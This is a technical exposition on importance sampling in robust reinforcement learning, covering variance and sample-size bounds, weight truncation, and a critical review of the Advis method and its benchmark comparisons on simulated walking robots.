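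Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, derive the version of the effective sample size that practitioners compute from data, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. It ranges from 1, when one sample has all the weight, to $N$, when the weights are equal. They also show that for any $f$ between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the weighted estimate is at most four times the second moment divided by $N$, so a sample many times larger than the second moment is always enough to estimate such quantities accurately.

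### Growth with the length of the episode

If the walker faces the same three-way gamble independently at every step, the second moment for $T$ steps is the one-step second moment raised to the power $T$, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages.

| Steps | Second moment, $\eta=0.1$ | Second moment, $\eta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | $7\times10^{12}$ |
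| 100 | 180 | $5\times10^{128}$ |
| 1,000 | $4\times10^{22}$ | about $10^{1287}$ |

With the stronger adversary, researchers would need about seven trillion ten-step trajectories to match a single direct sample. With the milder one, 1,000 ten-step trajectories are worth about 600 direct samples. The same number of 100-step trajectories is worth between five and six, and over a full Walker2D episode, 1,000 trajectories are worth practically nothing.

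Real steps are not independent, but the growth has the same form. Metelli and colleagues prove that the second moment for a change of policy is at most the largest one-step second moment over all states, raised to the power of the horizon. They call the bound extremely conservative, since few trajectories stay in the worst state throughout. Discounting can help the per-decision estimator, because the rewards with the largest weights are the most discounted. Their variance bound for this estimator stays finite at any horizon as long as the one-step second moment is below $1/\gamma^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$ this limit is 1.020, and even the milder adversary in the table has a one-step second moment of 1.053.

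A rectangular adversary, which chooses afresh at every step, is convenient for dynamic programming, but it makes the variance of trajectory weights explode because each step multiplies the weight by another ratio. An adversary that sets the friction once per episode adds only one ratio. The CVaR of the worst 5 per cent of episodes also avoids this growth. Its weight is 20 for those episodes and 0 for the rest, so the second moment is $0.05\times20^2=20$ at any horizon. A thousand episodes then have an effective sample size of 50, which is the number of episodes in the tail. Another way to avoid the product of ratios is to compare how often the target and the proposal visit each state, which gives a single ratio per transition.

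### Capping the weights

Truncation replaces each weight $w$ with $\min(w,M)$ for some cap $M$. This lowers the variance because no single sample can dominate, but it introduces bias because weights above $M$ are made too small.

Suppose we want to estimate how often the walker lurches in the worst case, where the correct answer is 0.426. The ordinary estimator has a standard error of 0.42 with 100 landings and 0.13 with 1,000. Capping the weights at 20 reduces the standard errors to 0.20 and 0.06, but each lurch now counts 20 times instead of 42.6, so the estimates centre on 0.20. As a result, the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and noise, falls from 0.42 to 0.30 with 100 landings but rises from 0.13 to 0.23 with 1,000.

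A sensible cap therefore rises with the batch size. Metelli and colleagues bound the bias by the largest absolute value of $f$ times $\mathbb E_q[w^2]/M$, and analyse the cap

$$M=\sqrt{\frac{3N\,\mathbb E_q[w^2]}{2\log(1/\delta)}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the resulting guarantee fails. At $\delta=0.05$ this gives a cap of about 31 for 100 landings and 98 for 1,000. The second cap is higher than any weight in the example, so it changes nothing. They do not truncate in their own algorithm, partly because the minimum is not differentiable and gradient methods need a derivative.

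In a worst-case problem, truncation reduces the weights of exactly the outcomes that the adversary favours. If we cap the weights at 20 and divide by their total, the estimated value of the walker's next state converges to 5.38 instead of 4.16. That is the correct value for a milder adversary than the designers specified, so the error again makes the agent look better than it is.

Other methods shrink the ratio at each step instead of the product. *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces* (2023) groups several of these together, including Retrace and Tree Backup, because each decides how much to cut using only the current state and action. Retrace caps every ratio at 1. Tree Backup, which Precup and colleagues introduced, replaces the ratio with the target policy's action probability, so it doesn't need to know the behaviour policy. Both apply these factors to corrections to a learned value,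 not to whole returns. Smaller factors limit how far back along the trajectory each correction reaches, but in problems small enough for a table of values, both methods still converge to the right answer if the dynamics are the same in the data and the target. When an adversary changes the next state, the correction also needs a dynamics ratio, and capping that ratio brings the bias back.

### How many samples are enough

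The second moment gives a safe sample size that may be far larger than necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that the relevant number is often about $e^L$, where $L=D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the KL divergence of the target from the proposal. For the ordinary estimate $I_n(f)$ from $n=e^{L+t}$ samples, with $t\ge0$, they show that

$$\mathbb E\,\big|I_n(f)-\mathbb E_p[f]\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_p[f^2]}\left(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{\Pr\big(\log w(Y)>L+t/2\big)}\right),$$

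where $Y$ is a draw from the target. In the other direction, with only $n=e^{L-t}$ samples, the probability that the average weight reaches $1-\delta$ is at most

$$e^{-t/2}+\frac{\Pr\big(\log w(Y)\le L-t/2\big)}{1-\delta}.$$

The weights should average 1, but if the sample is much too small, even their average will usually be wrong. A similar result has been proved for the weighted estimator.

The theorem requires the samples to be independent draws from the proposal, which whole trajectories can satisfy but successive transitions generally do not. The proposal must be able to produce everything that the target can, and $f$ must have a finite mean square under the target. The threshold $e^L$ is useful only if $\log w(Y)$ stays close to its average, $L$. If it typically deviates from $L$ by $s$, the theorem only narrows the required sample size to between about $e^{L-s}$ and $e^{L+s}$, up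 to constants in the exponent.

One step of the walking example has a KL divergence of 1.67 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), so $e^L$ is about 5. Five landings are not enough, because there is a 95 per cent chance that none of them is a lurch. Under the target distribution, the log weights of −1.25, 1.25 and 3.75 have a mean of 1.67 and a standard deviation of 2.0, so the last condition fails. The upper bound is also loose, since it requires about 340 landings to guarantee an average error below 0.36 times the root mean square of $f$.

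Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate theorem for estimating the probability of a particular event, where the relevant divergence is that of the target restricted to the event. For a lurch, this divergence is $\log(1/0.01)$, which gives a sample size of 100, the average number of ordinary landings per lurch.

For ten steps, the KL divergences add up to 16.7 nats and $e^L$ is about $2\times10^7$. The standard deviation of the log weight grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to 6.4, but the range within one standard deviation, from $e^{16.7-6.4}$ to $e^{16.7+6.4}$, still runs from about 30,000 trajectories to 10 billion. With $2\times10^7$ trajectories, there is a chance of over 60 per cent that none contains five or more lurches, although such trajectories make up 43 per cent of the worst-case distribution. As episodes get longer, the spread shrinks relative to $L$, so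 the threshold becomes sharper, but the number of trajectories needed becomes impossibly large.

The second moment for the same ten steps was $7\times10^{12}$, more than 100,000 times larger. The second moment is the average weight under the target distribution, and the KL divergence is the average log weight under the same distribution. A few very large weights can dominate the average weight while hardly changing the average log weight. In the example, trajectories with nine or ten lurches account for 88 per cent of the second moment but only 0.3 per cent of the worst-case distribution. If the quantity of interest is bounded, an estimate that misses all of these trajectories is usually fine, because they make up so little of the distribution. The estimator's variance is still very large, because it very occasionally samples one of them, with a weight of up to $2\times10^{16}$.

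Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, also makes the general point that a small mean squared error is sufficient but not necessary for success. The second moment can be infinite when the KL divergence is small. Suppose the ordinary gusts of wind on a robot follow a normal distribution, and the adversary doubles their variance. A formula in Sanz-Alonso and Wang shows that the second moment is then infinite, yet the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats.

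The gap is sometimes narrower. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, apply both measures to the simulation of rare events under weak noise and find that the required sample size grows at the same rate under either one. The choice of measure also depends on how much harm a rare large error would do. Someone estimating a return once may accept a tiny chance of a wildly wrong answer, but a training run computes thousands of estimates, and one enormous weight could produce an update that ruins the policy. The second moment therefore deserves more attention in training.

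### A bound for policy optimisation

The two measures belong to one family, the Rényi divergences. At order 1 the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence, at order 2 it is the logarithm of the second moment, and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest possible weight. Metelli and colleagues write $d_2(p\,\|\,q)$ for the exponential of the order-2 divergence, which is $\mathbb E_q[w^2]$ itself. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

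$$\mathbb E_p[f]\;\ge\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w(x_i)f(x_i)\;-\;\|f\|_\infty\sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)\,d_2(p\,\|\,q)}{\delta N}},$$

where $\|f\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of $f$. The result requires independent samples, a bounded $f$ and a finite second moment.

For 1,000 landings and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is 6.1. Subtracting it from an estimate of 4.16 gives a negative lower bound on a value that cannot be negative. Reducing the term to 1 would take about 37,000 landings. The bound is loose because its proof uses only the variance of the estimate, and bounds that variance by treating every outcome as the largest value, 10.

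An optimiser that only maximises the reweighted return will favour policies that put nearly all their probability on the luckiest trajectory in the batch. Metelli and colleagues use the bound to limit this. They subtract $\lambda\sqrt{d_2/N}$ from the estimated return, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and collect new data after each round of optimisation. An adversary fitted to stored data can instead put its weight on the unluckiest trajectory. A KL budget limits this too, but designers set the budget according to the disturbances they expect, and unlike the penalty, it does not tighten when the batch is small.

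### Estimates that only look stable

High variance is much easier to recognise after large weights appear in the data than before. Once they appear, the estimate jumps from batch to batch, the error bars are wide, and the effective sample size is low.

A batch of 50 ordinary landings has a 61 per cent chance of containing no lurch. A typical batch without a lurch has 45 clean landings and 5 stumbles. Its weighted estimate is 7.1 with an apparent standard error of 0.6, so the correct answer of 4.16 is about five standard errors away. The effective sample size computed from the batch is 14, but the correct figure is 2.6. If the next landing were a lurch, the estimate would fall to about 3 and the error bars would widen.

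With longer episodes, a batch usually contains none of the trajectories that are typical of the worst case. Among 1,000 ten-step trajectories, there is an 89 per cent chance that none contains three or more lurches, although 87 per cent of worst-case trajectories do. The weights in such batches average about 0.13 instead of 1. A low average is a useful warning sign, but it does not always appear. In the earlier example, a walker falls in one ordinary episode out of 10,000 and one worst-case episode out of 10. If a batch of 1,000 episodes has no falls, every episode gets a weight of 0.9, so the average looks almost right. The computed effective sample size is then 1,000, although the true figure is about 10.

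Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance is not a reliable test of convergence. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimate will very probably pass the test, and this size is the same for every problem, however far apart the target and the proposal are. The sizes in the proof are astronomical, but the failure also occurs in small experiments. They used tosses of a fair coin to represent 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even where the actual error was large.

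Penalties computed from the same weights share this weakness. Metelli and colleagues point out that if all the weights in a batch are near zero, the average of their squares is also near zero, so the estimated divergence is smallest when the two distributions are very far apart. Because the expected weight is 1, they can construct an estimate that is about 2 in this case, which can still be far too low. They prefer to calculate the divergence at each step exactly from the two policies' formulas and multiply the results along each trajectory. This estimate is biased but varies much less.

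Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest monitoring the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated batches, and accepting the sample only when this share is below a threshold such as 1 per cent. In the coin experiment, this test correctly identified the samples that were too small. But they also describe a case where it fails. Many outcomes are equally likely to be sampled, but the target puts more than half its probability on one of them. Until that outcome appears, all the weights are equal, so the test can accept a sample that misses it. The walker that falls once in 10,000 episodes is nearly the same case, since the largest share in a batch without falls is only 0.1 per cent.

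A more dependable check uses the KL divergence, if it is known from outside the batch. In most applications it isn't, because people turn to importance sampling when they know little about the target, but in robust reinforcement learning with a KL budget the designers choose it. An adversary that spends a budget of $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps produces trajectories with a total divergence of $T\epsilon$, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Even the mild adversary in the table, with a budget of 0.0214 per step, reaches 21.4 nats over a full 1,000-step episode, which requires a sample of around two billion trajectories. The designers can calculate this before collecting any data, and narrow error bars from a few thousand trajectories are no reason to disregard it.

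## Robust training by reweighting ordinary trajectories

The product of the importance weights over a full Walker2d episode varies too much to be useful, even against a mild adversary. Advis, the method of Andam and colleagues, also multiplies weights along trajectories. The variance stays manageable because the adversary can falsify only observations, the products usually cover short stretches of an episode, and training makes the policy less sensitive to the attack, which brings the weights closer to 1.

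### From false observations to worst-case actions

Advis lets the adversary change each coordinate of the observed state by at most $\epsilon$. The policy draws joint torques from a Gaussian distribution. A neural network computes the mean torque for each joint from the observed state, but the spread around these means does not depend on the state, so a false observation can change only the means.

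The first step is to find out how far the means can move. Advis uses convex relaxation, a family of methods that pass a whole range of inputs through a network and return lower and upper limits for each output. The true range always lies within these limits but may be much narrower. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input that lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Their difference is always zero, but interval bound propagation, the simplest of these methods, treats the units as independent and gives a range of −0.1 to 0.1. When Andam and colleagues measured how much an attack could change the policy, relaxation gave far higher figures than a direct search for bad observations. The search can miss the worst observation, so the true figure lies between the two.

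Advis then borrows a formula from Radial, an earlier training method. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, designed it to make good actions as unlikely as possible and bad actions as likely as possible. For each recorded action $a_t$ with estimated advantage $A_t$, the worst-case density is

$$\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)=\begin{cases}\mathcal N(a_t;\mu^{+},\Sigma) & \text{if } A_t>0\\ \mathcal N(a_t;\mu^{-},\Sigma) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

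where $\Sigma$ is the policy's covariance, $\mu^{+}$ is the mean within the limits that lies farthest from $a_t$, and $\mu^{-}$ is the nearest one. Distances are in units of the policy's own scatter.

For example, a single torque might ordinarily have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with the mean limited to between −0.5 and 0.5. If the robot applied a torque of 1 and did better than usual, the formula moves the mean to −0.5, which makes that action 0.54 times as likely. If it applied −1 and did worse than usual, the mean also moves to −0.5, which makes that action 1.45 times as likely.

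### Weights, losses and safeguards

The weight up to step $t$ is the product of these ratios:

$$\rho_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

The denominator comes from the policy that collected the data, and the numerator from the current network with parameters $\theta$, so training can change the weights. Advis combines them with the recorded rewards using the per-decision, weighted or weighted per-decision estimator. The result, $\hat J$, is meant to be the return under attack. It enters one of three losses, where $J$ is the ordinary return:

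| Loss | Formula | $J=2{,}000$, $\hat J=1{,}500$ | $J=2{,}000$, $\hat J=2{,}100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | $-\hat J$ | −1,500 | −2,100 |
| Squared difference | $(J-\hat J)^2$ | 250,000 | 10,000 |
| Loss of return | $\max(0,J-\hat J)$ | 500 | 0 |

Advis multiplies the chosen loss by a coefficient and adds it to PPO's usual loss. An estimate above the ordinary return is usually noise. The first loss rewards it, the second penalizes it, and the third is unaffected by it. Noise can also create a loss when the two returns are actually equal. For example, if $\hat J$ then has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 100, the third loss still averages about 40.

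Training can reduce these losses by making the network less sensitive to its inputs, which narrows the limits, or by moving the mean torques towards those in high-return trajectories. Lower sensitivity also controls the variance of the weights. If a Gaussian shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, the weights have a second moment of $e^{\delta^2}$. If an attack shifts all six of Walker2d's mean torques by half a standard deviation, the second moment over 64 steps is about $5\times10^{41}$. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations gives only 2.6 over 64 steps, but about 3 million over a full 1,000-step episode.

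Andam and colleagues therefore raise the attack budget gradually from zero to its full value over the first 75 per cent of training. They also cut each episode into consecutive windows and, in the basic version, restart the product at 1 in each window. For the two per-decision estimators, they can cap the log weights. For the weighted estimator, they rearrange the sums to prevent numerical overflow, which leaves the variance unchanged. Another option is to drop the discount, because rewards late in a long episode would otherwise count for almost nothing ($0.99^{999}$ is about 0.00004).

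### Is the estimate unbiased?

Andam and colleagues describe their estimates of worst-case performance as unbiased or consistent, depending on the estimator. That would be true if $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ were a policy that an adversary could bring about. An adversary must choose a false observation before the agent draws its action, so one set of means has to serve for every possible action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the correct equation for the value of a fixed policy under the best such adversary:

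$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big],$$

where $B(s)$ is the set of observations that the adversary may send in state $s$. The minimum stands outside the sum over actions. The closed form in effect moves it inside, because it picks a new mean for each action after the agent has drawn it. The resulting densities need not add up to one, and usually no single policy has them all.

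This is not a problem for Radial, which needs only an upper bound on a one-step loss. Summing the worst cases for separate actions gives a valid bound, because the sum is always at least as bad as the worst case for all of them together. Importance sampling, however, needs an actual probability distribution.

The size of the error depends on how actions affect the outcome. The table uses the single torque from above, with a value of 10 for a clean landing and 0 for a lurch. The ordinary and per-decision estimators converge to the unnormalised figure for one landing, and the weighted estimators converge to the normalised figure.

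| Effect of the torque | Ordinary value | Correct worst case | Total of $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ | Unnormalised estimate | Normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean if positive, otherwise a lurch | 5.00 | 3.09 | 1.01 | 3.09 | 3.06 |
| Clean if between −1 and 1, otherwise a lurch | 6.83 | 6.25 | 1.10 | 4.83 | 4.39 |
| None: half the landings are clean by luck | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.01 | 3.09 | 3.06 |

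In the first row, moving the mean to −0.5 is the right attack for nearly every torque, so the closed form almost matches a real adversary. In the second row, the closed form moves the mean up to make large positive torques more likely and down to make large negative ones more likely. A single false observation can't do both, so the estimate is much too low.

The third row shows a different problem, in the extreme case where the advantage depends entirely on luck. PPO estimates advantages partly from the rewards that follow an action, so the same torque can have a positive advantage after a lucky gust and a negative one after an unlucky gust. The closed form then makes unlucky landings more common, although an adversary that falsifies observations cannot change the wind. A good critic reduces this effect, but noise in the advantages always contributes to it.

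A total above one compounds with each step. If the walker faces the situation in the second row ten times in succession, the per-decision estimate for the fifth landing is 7.09, higher than the ordinary value. For the tenth landing, it is over 11, although no landing is worth more than 10. The weighted estimators divide out the excess, but they still converge to a return that no permitted attack produces.

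The implied adversary is also short-sighted. The sign of the advantage depends on what happens if nobody attacks the agent afterwards, whereas the equation above uses values under continued attack. A real adversary might steer the robot into a posture that is harmless in ordinary walking and dangerous only if the false readings continue. The closed form can therefore overestimate the harm an attack does at a single step yet underestimate the harm of a long attack.

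Training can still work with such an estimate, but Advis makes more sense as a penalty on sensitivity, weighted by return, than as a measurement of worst-case performance.

### What short windows leave out

Weights over a full episode would estimate the return of an agent under attack from the first step, whereas weights that restart in each window estimate what happens when an attack begins partway through an ordinary walk and lasts until the window ends. The windows' starting states keep their ordinary frequencies, even if a long attack would make some of them much more common.

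Suppose the walker leans badly in 1 per cent of ordinary steps but would lean badly in 30 per cent under a sustained attack. If an attacked window yields 100 points when it starts upright and 20 when it starts in a lean, the average is about 99 with ordinary starting states and 76 with those from a sustained attack. The shorter the window, the more the estimate depends on the starting states and the less on the weights.

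Andam and colleagues offer a version that carries each window's weight into the next. This can restore the right proportions of starting states if the weights are otherwise correct, but it also brings back the variance of long products. The carried weight enters the gradient as a constant, so optimizing $\hat J$ does not directly train the network to prevent the lean in the earlier window. Some information still crosses the boundary because the advantage estimates depend on later rewards.

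### How Advis performed

Andam and colleagues compared Advis with five other methods on three simulated robots: Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. They trained all the agents with PPO for 2 million steps, using three random seeds and networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The attack budgets were 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

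Three of the competing methods use the same kind of bounds on the policy's output as Advis. Radial applies the worst-case density to each step separately inside PPO's clipped loss. WocaR-RL uses the bounds to train an extra critic that predicts worst-case values. Zhang and colleagues and another group independently proposed the third, SA-Reg, in 2020. It penalises the largest KL divergence between the action distributions for the true state and for any permitted false state. For a Gaussian policy, this is half the squared distance between the means, measured in standard deviations. SA-Reg weights all states equally, whether or not a wrong action there would do harm.

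A theorem justifies SA-Reg by bounding how much value the policy loses under the best adversary. The loss is at most a constant $\alpha$ times the total variation distance between the two action distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Here $\alpha=2\left[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]\max|r|$, which is about 39,600 when $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards are between 0 and 2. With these values, an agent can lose at most 200 points of discounted return, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.005. The theorem supports reducing sensitivity but does not predict how much return a trained policy will lose.

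The remaining two methods, SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA, train the agent on rollouts with a learned adversary.

Three types of learned attacker tested the finished agents. Robust Sarsa learns to predict the agent's return for each action, then looks for a false observation that triggers an action with a low predicted return. SA-RL trains a second agent to choose the false observations directly. PA-AD trains a second agent to choose a harmful action, then searches for a false observation that triggers it. The three types had 144, 200 and 432 settings respectively, with three seeds per setting, so every agent faced 2,328 attackers. Each attack ran for 1,000 episodes.

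For each attack, Andam and colleagues averaged the middle half of the returns (the interquartile mean). The worst return in the table is the lowest of these averages, so it reflects typical episodes against the strongest attacker and leaves out the worst quarter of them. The figures after ± are standard deviations of episode returns.

| Method | HalfCheetah, clean | HalfCheetah, worst | Hopper, clean | Hopper, worst | Walker2d, clean | Walker2d, worst |
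|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advis | 4,781 ± 183 | 4,111 ± 729 | 2,600 ± 413 | 1,569 ± 267 | 4,627 ± 907 | 2,155 ± 1,463 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 ± 36 | 3,796 ± 92 | 3,555 ± 5 | 1,129 ± 917 | 6,129 ± 883 | 401 ± 2,097 |
| Radial | 4,054 ± 522 | 4,028 ± 533 | 3,487 ± 76 | 859 ± 52 | 3,114 ± 188 | 543 ± 658 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 ± 794 | 343 ± 470 | 3,261 ± 2 | 869 ± 52 | 6,132 ± 344 | 222 ± 1,862 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 ± 735 | 1,934 ± 1,098 | 3,106 ± 3 | 615 ± 71 | 5,781 ± 127 | 1,624 ± 1,286 |
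| WocaR-RL | 5,666 ± 412 | −89 ± 162 | 3,317 ± 1 | 596 ± 499 | 6,403 ± 294 | 185 ± 1,907 |

Advis had the highest worst return on all three robots. On HalfCheetah, it beat SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA by a wide margin but Radial by only 83 points, which is small compared with standard deviations of 729 and 533. On Hopper, its clean return was the lowest of the six methods, almost 1,000 points below SA-Reg. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies the same kind of conflict between robustness and return in practical policy optimisation, although theory suggests that a policy can be robust and still achieve optimal return.

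The Walker2d results vary most. SA-Reg's interquartile mean of 401 with a standard deviation of 2,097 suggests that most attacked episodes ended in an early fall while others went on much longer. Andam and colleagues also computed CVaR across attackers, here the average return against the strongest fraction $\alpha$ of them. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Advis led for every $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 per cent. On Walker2d, it beat SA-Reg only up to 2 per cent, or about 47 attackers, and SA-Reg did better from there to 10 per cent. Advis is therefore better on this robot only against the strongest attacks, which matter most if an adversary can tune its method before using it. The crossover point also depends on how many weak settings the researchers happened to include in their search.

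In further tests using only the Robust Sarsa attack, Advis again beat SA-Reg and Radial when all three used A3C, another actor-critic algorithm, instead of PPO. The margin on Hopper was negligible, with worst returns of 996 for Advis, 992 for SA-Reg and 955 for Radial. On Walker2d, doubling the attack budget from 0.05 to 0.1 reduced Advis's return from 3,190 to 910, SA-Reg's from 803 to 107, and Radial's from 543 to 476.

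The two weighted estimators generally did better than the per-decision one, particularly against the strongest attackers, and the weighted per-decision estimator varied least. Normalising the weights may have helped by limiting the damage from densities that do not add up to one, but lower variance could also explain the result. None of the three losses was best on every robot.

### Training time

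The table gives training times on HalfCheetah relative to ordinary PPO.

| Method | Time relative to PPO |
|---|---|
| Advis, as tested | 0.74 |
| Advis, with batches close to the others' size | 1.42 |
| SA-Reg | 1.86 |
| Radial | 2.03 |
| WocaR-RL | 2.11 |
| SA-ATLA | 2.14 |
| PA-ATLA | 3.87 |

Advis appears faster than PPO only because it ran five copies of the environment at once instead of two and used larger batches. With similar batches, it took 42 per cent longer than PPO. Computing the limits took 22 per cent of the total time and the adversarial loss only 4 per cent, so the reweighting itself takes very little time. Advis is still faster than SA-Reg and Radial, but probably not because of its method either. All three compute limits for the same kind of network, yet this step took Advis little more than half as long as the other two.

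### What the comparison isolates

Radial is the most informative comparison because it uses the same worst-case density but does not multiply ratios across steps. The gaps of about 700 points on Hopper and 1,600 on Walker2d suggest that combining weights and rewards over several steps helps, but other differences could contribute. Advis used more parallel environments, larger batches and higher learning rates. Its search covered at least 90 combinations of settings, not counting the choices of estimator and loss, compared with at most 72 for Radial. Andam and colleagues varied the estimator and the loss but did not test a one-step product of ratios with everything else unchanged.

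They also chose each method's final settings by its results against the full set of attackers, then reported results against the same attackers. This makes every method look somewhat better than it would against new attackers, and the effect is larger for methods with more settings to choose from.

The Radial baseline may also differ from the original. Andam and colleagues found that Oikarinen and colleagues' code minimised a different loss from the one in the Radial paper, and they implemented the paper's version.

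The comparison with adversarial rollouts has further limits. Andam and colleagues tested each method alone to isolate its contribution, whereas earlier work often combined them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, introduced SA-ATLA and obtained their best results by adding an SA-Reg penalty and a network with memory:

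| Version of SA-ATLA in the 2021 tests | HalfCheetah, worst | Hopper, worst | Walker2d, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 2,170 | 976 | 2,213 |
| Network with memory | 2,485 | 1,224 | 3,219 |
| Network with memory and SA-Reg penalty | 4,806 | 1,772 | 3,239 |

The scores in the last row are higher than Advis's worst returns on all three robots. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because the 2021 tests used an older version of the simulator and did not include PA-AD. The scores do show that adding a regulariser and memory can greatly improve training on adversarial rollouts. Showing that Advis beats plain SA-ATLA is therefore not enough to show that it beats the best method built on such rollouts.

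Training length also affects the comparison. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained SA-ATLA for 5 million steps on these robots and ordinary PPO for only 2 million, because training against an adversary usually takes longer to converge. Andam and colleagues trained every agent for 2 million. Training the adversaries in SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA took about as many additional environment steps, so these methods used roughly twice as much experience as Advis and may still have stopped too early. The result supports using Advis when environment steps are scarce, but it doesn't show which approach gives the most robust policy with ample training.

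All these agents also had small networks and at most 17 state inputs. Interval limits tend to loosen as networks get deeper, which moves $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ further from anything an adversary could achieve.

### Why the attackers need tuning

The 2021 tests of SA-ATLA already used 100 to 200 learned SA-RL attackers per agent. Andam and colleagues argue that using many attackers is not enough if their settings suit a different defence. They trained agents with six defences and attacked each one with the same 432 PA-AD settings. They then measured how much the most damaging 5 per cent of settings, about 22, overlapped between defences. The overlap was low, so an attacker tuned against one defence may be weak against another and make the second defence look safer than it is.

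The type of attacker can matter just as much. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA had a return of 4,701 under the strongest SA-RL attack, while Advis had 2,155, so a test with SA-RL alone would have ranked PA-ATLA far ahead. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the order was reversed, and PA-ATLA had 1,624 while Advis had 3,190.

The earlier results for Radial also came from an easier test. Oikarinen and colleagues reported that it had an average return of 3,895 on Walker2d at a budget of 0.15. Andam and colleagues recorded a worst return of 543 at a third of that budget. The attack in the earlier test searches for the observation that changes the agent's action most, without learning which changes do the most harm. The agents in that test had also trained for about 4.1 million steps, so the attack may not explain the whole difference.

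Averages across attackers can also mislead. Among five agents that faced all 432 PA-AD settings, one that failed catastrophically against some of them had a higher mean and median return than one that never did. The minimum return avoids this mistake, but it depends on finding the strongest attacker. To save effort, Andam and colleagues sampled Robust Sarsa settings at random against PA-ATLA. As the samples grew from 7 to 14, 28 and 56 settings, they came closer to the strongest attack in the full search, but none beat it. Even the full search only sets an upper limit on an agent's worst-case return, since a stronger attacker may exist outside it.

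## States that ordinary data never reach

Importance weights can correct for how often an outcome appears in the data, but they can't add outcomes that never appear. Advis avoids this problem in principle because a Gaussian policy gives every torque some probability, so any action that a false observation could trigger might also occur in an ordinary episode. But pushes and changes to the floor may lead to states that ordinary episodes never reach.

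### The support condition

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives non-zero probability. Reweighting can reproduce an adversary's dynamics $\tilde P$ only if their support lies inside that of the ordinary dynamics $P$:

$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)>0\;\Rightarrow\;P(s'\mid s,a)>0.$$

Suppose the training floor is so good that the walker never lurches. It lands cleanly with probability 0.91 and stumbles with probability 0.09. The adversary moves a probability of 0.2 from clean landings to lurches, so the new probabilities are 0.71 for a clean landing, 0.09 for a stumble and 0.20 for a lurch. Clean landings then get a weight of 0.78 and stumbles a weight of 1, but the data contain no lurches to weight.

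If a lurch is worth 3, and the other outcomes are worth 10 and 5 as before, the correct average is 8.15. The ordinary estimator converges to 7.55, because leaving out the lurches amounts to valuing them at zero. The weighted estimator converges to 9.44, because dividing by the total weight amounts to valuing them at the average of everything else. The weights average 0.8 instead of 1, which shows that a fifth of the worst case is missing, but the data contain no information about what that fifth is worth.

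Whether the condition holds depends on how the designers limit the adversary. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) point out in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* that KL and $\chi^2$ budgets satisfy it automatically. (The $\chi^2$ divergence is the second moment of the weights minus one.) A total variation budget does not, and it would allow the move in this example.

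### Zero and almost zero

A KL budget guarantees only that any outcome the adversary can produce has a nonzero probability under the ordinary dynamics. Suppose one landing in a billion is worth 0 and all the others are worth 10. With the budget of 1.67 from the earlier examples, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad landing to nearly 10 per cent, so the true worst-case value is about 9.0. A sample of a million ordinary landings will almost certainly contain no bad ones, in which case any reweighting gives 10 and the effective sample size doesn't show the error.

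Enough data would eventually include a rare state, but never one with zero probability. In practice, this difference matters little when the wait is longer than any training run. In one example from Lu and colleagues, the agent enters a bad state with probability $2^{-H}$ per step, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. For episodes of 40 steps, that is about one step in a trillion.

### A problem that interaction cannot solve

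In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) construct a very small problem that no algorithm can solve by ordinary interaction. It has a good state, which gives one point per step, and a bad state, which gives none. Each episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state. In the ordinary environment, the agent stays in the good state whatever it does.

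Two versions of the environment differ only in the bad state. In one version, action 0 is the better way back to the good state, and in the other, action 1 is. The better action succeeds with probability $p$ and the worse one with a smaller probability $q$. The adversary may move up to $\sigma$ of the probability at every step, where $\sigma$ is at most $q$. Its best attack sends the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability $\sigma$, so a robust policy must take the better action there. Ordinary episodes never visit the bad state, so the data are identical in both versions.

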